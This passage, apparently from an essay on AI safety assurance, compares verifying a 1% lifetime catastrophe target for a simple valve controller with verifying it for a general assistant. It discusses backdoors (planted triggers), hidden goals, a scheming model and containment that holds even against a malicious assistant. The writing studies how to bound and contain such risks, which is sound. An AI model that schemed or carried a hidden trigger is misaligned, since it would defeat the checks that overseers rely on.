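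Shlegeris's other reasons are about choosing research. Cryptographers assume, without claiming it is always true, that someone reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Other researchers concentrate on unlikely disasters because their work matters most there. If the chance of doom follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances, a small advance changes it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same work reduces the chance of doom about 25 times as much when p is 50%. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected.

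Shlegeris also defends working on individually far-fetched scenarios, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data, because there may be 100 equally plausible ones. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, together they could account for all of a 1% lifetime target.

Mary Phuong's suggestion in the post usefully separates the question of when you should believe that things will go badly from the question of when you should focus your effort on cases where they do. Only an answer to the first question helps a regulator assess the risk of deployment.

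Christiano works on the worst case in the second sense. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes looking for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in serious misalignment. He likes this approach partly because inventing one such story is quicker than finding out how real models behave. He guesses that there is a 25–50% chance of finding such a training method. At best, he expects convincing arguments for its safety and some years of unsuccessful searching for a failure story, not a literal proof.

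A researcher who always assumes the worst can still accept a numerical target for deployment, and an engineer who isn't at all pessimistic can insist on a worst-case guarantee for a 20-bit controller because it takes so little effort to get one.

### A procedure, with both systems

**1. Define the catastrophe and set the lifetime target.** For the controller, the catastrophe is opening a line under pressure. For the assistant, suppose it is an action or answer that leads to at least 1,000 deaths. Both have had a 1% lifetime target so far, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is lenient. If an assistant could kill everyone, the NRC's 0.1% rule for people near a plant would have to cover all of us. If accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the rule would limit the probability of catastrophe to 5 in 10 million a year, or 1.5 in a million over three years. That is more than 6,000 times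 stricter than 1%, and allows a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per use. The following steps keep the 1% target, since the assistant can't be shown to meet even that.

**The second step is to divide the target between shared faults and independent failures**, for example 0.5% each. The portion for shared faults stays a lifetime figure, because a flaw in the weights is present in every use. Shared faults include a wrong specification or a memory the engineers overlooked for the controller, and a hidden goal or a planted trigger for the assistant.

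**3. Derive the per-use budget.** The controller reads about 100 million commands, so dividing the full 1% among them gives a budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per command. The half for independent failures gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹. For the assistant's 1.1 trillion uses, the corresponding budgets are 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per use.

**4. Compare the budget with the smallest input probability and the density ratio.** If the controller's commands are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. The budget is 10,000 times lower, so even one failing command would exceed it. The assistant's budget is thousands of orders of magnitude above its smallest input probability, so it allows a vast number of failing prompts, as long as prompts are as likely in use as in testing. If some could be up to 1,000 times likelier in use (a density ratio of 1,000), the developer has to show a failure probability of 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁸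 in testing. If attackers can find and send any prompt, the assistant needs a worst-case guarantee that no prompt fails reliably.

**5. Compare the budget with what the evidence can show.** A computer can run all 1,048,576 commands through the controller. If none fails, the commands use none of the budget, no matter how often each one is sent or who sends it. The hardware can still break at random. At 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the border between levels 3 and 4 of IEC 61508, the chance of a dangerous failure over the controller's life is about 0.03%, well within the 0.5% budgeted for independent failures. Engineers can reduce the remaining doubt about the specification and the design by reading both.

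By the rule of three, showing that the assistant meets its target would take about 660 trillion random tests without a failure. The best forecasts from real conversations only go down to rates of about 10⁻⁵, which is two billion times too high. The part of the target allotted to shared faults is no easier to meet. Even in Greenblatt's optimistic case, there is a 3% chance that the model is scheming, so other safeguards would have to stop a scheming model five times out of six to bring the risk down to 0.5%.

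| | Valve controller | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime target | 1% over 100 million commands | 1% over 1.1 trillion uses |
| Whole target, per use | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Half for independent failures, per use | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Smallest input probability | About 10⁻⁶, if all are equally likely | At most 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹ |
| Failing inputs the budget permits | None | A vast number, if use matches testing |
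| Tests needed | About a million, one per command | 660 trillion, drawn at random |
| Time needed | A millisecond | 1,800 years at a billion tests a day |

How strict a target sounds is a poor guide to how hard it is to meet. The controller's worst-case guarantee is easy to check, but nobody can check the assistant's promise, even though it is weaker, at least on paper.

### When the evidence falls short

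The developer of the assistant can still change the system, its use or the target.

**Restricting the inputs** can make it possible to test every one. Suppose the assistant reads only a form with 30 yes-or-no questions and always gives the same answer to the same form. There are about a billion possible forms, so at a billion tests a day the developer can try them all in just over a day. The developer still needs a way to judge a billion answers, and users can no longer ask whatever they want. That may be acceptable for a medical triage tool, but it would make a general assistant much less useful.

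**Limiting the number of uses.** Three billion random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the 0.5% risk allowed for independent failures covers five million uses. The assistant reaches that number in about seven minutes, while a specialised model that a few laboratories consult might take years. The limit helps only if the model's inputs resemble the tested ones, and it doesn't protect against a fault that the first bad input would trigger.

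A second barrier between the assistant's mistake and the catastrophe can make the mistake recoverable by giving people time to undo it. In an FAA example, a backup aircraft part has a hidden fault at most one time in 1,000, and the main part fails at most once in a million flight hours, so both fail together at most once in a billion flight hours.

The same multiplication doesn't bring the assistant to its target. Suppose tests show a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and an independent barrier stops all but one failure in 100,000, which matches the best per-demand figure in IEC 61508. Catastrophes then happen on one use in 10 billion, about 22,000 times too often. Another independent barrier of the same quality would be enough in theory. But all the barriers might misclassify the same dangerous plan as safe, and the FAA would then count their failures as a single failure.

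The nuclear panel separated prevention from containment for a related reason. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can cause multiple failures. So it also wanted a limit on how often a melt leads to a large release. Modest claims about prevention and containment, each with its own evidence, are easier to defend than one extreme claim about the whole system.

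**One option is to prove a narrower property.** Suppose the assistant can affect the plant only by sending 20-bit commands to the valve controller, and the controller refuses any command that would open a line under pressure. Engineers can check that refusal for every command and every relevant pressure state. They don't have to examine the assistant's 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts, because the assistant can send only the same million commands whatever the prompt. The proof holds even if the assistant is malicious, as long as it can't reprogram the controller or falsify the pressure readings.

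This seems the most promising option for preventing physical harm. It doesn't cover an answer that teaches someone to make a weapon, because an assistant limited to a list of allowed sentences wouldn't be useful. It also doesn't cover a series of individually harmless commands that together cause damage, unless the engineers include the relevant history in the check.

If none of this is enough, the developer can report the higher risk that the evidence supports. If the best defensible estimate for the assistant is 3% over three years, reporting 3% is more useful than reporting 1% based on an untested assumption. A regulator can weigh the 3% risk against the benefits and the alternatives, or reject it. Changing the target after seeing the evidence is legitimate only if the change is public and the people who accept the extra risk have the authority to do so.

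### Signs of a badly set target

A target such as "less than one in a million" needs a unit. Per use, it would permit the assistant 1,000 catastrophes a day, while per year it would permit about three chances in a million of a catastrophe over the whole deployment. A per-use target also needs a stated number of uses. If traffic grows tenfold and the developer keeps the same per-use limit, the permitted lifetime risk grows almost tenfold without anyone having decided to accept the increase.

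A target with no stated input distribution is just as hard to interpret. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ means something different on last year's conversations, on a red team's prompts, and on inputs chosen by an attacker. A developer who publishes the rate without the distribution has usually measured it on the easiest of the three.

A calculated probability deserves suspicion when it is smaller than the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. A developer who calculates a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² should add the risk from a possible mistake in the analysis and report the total.
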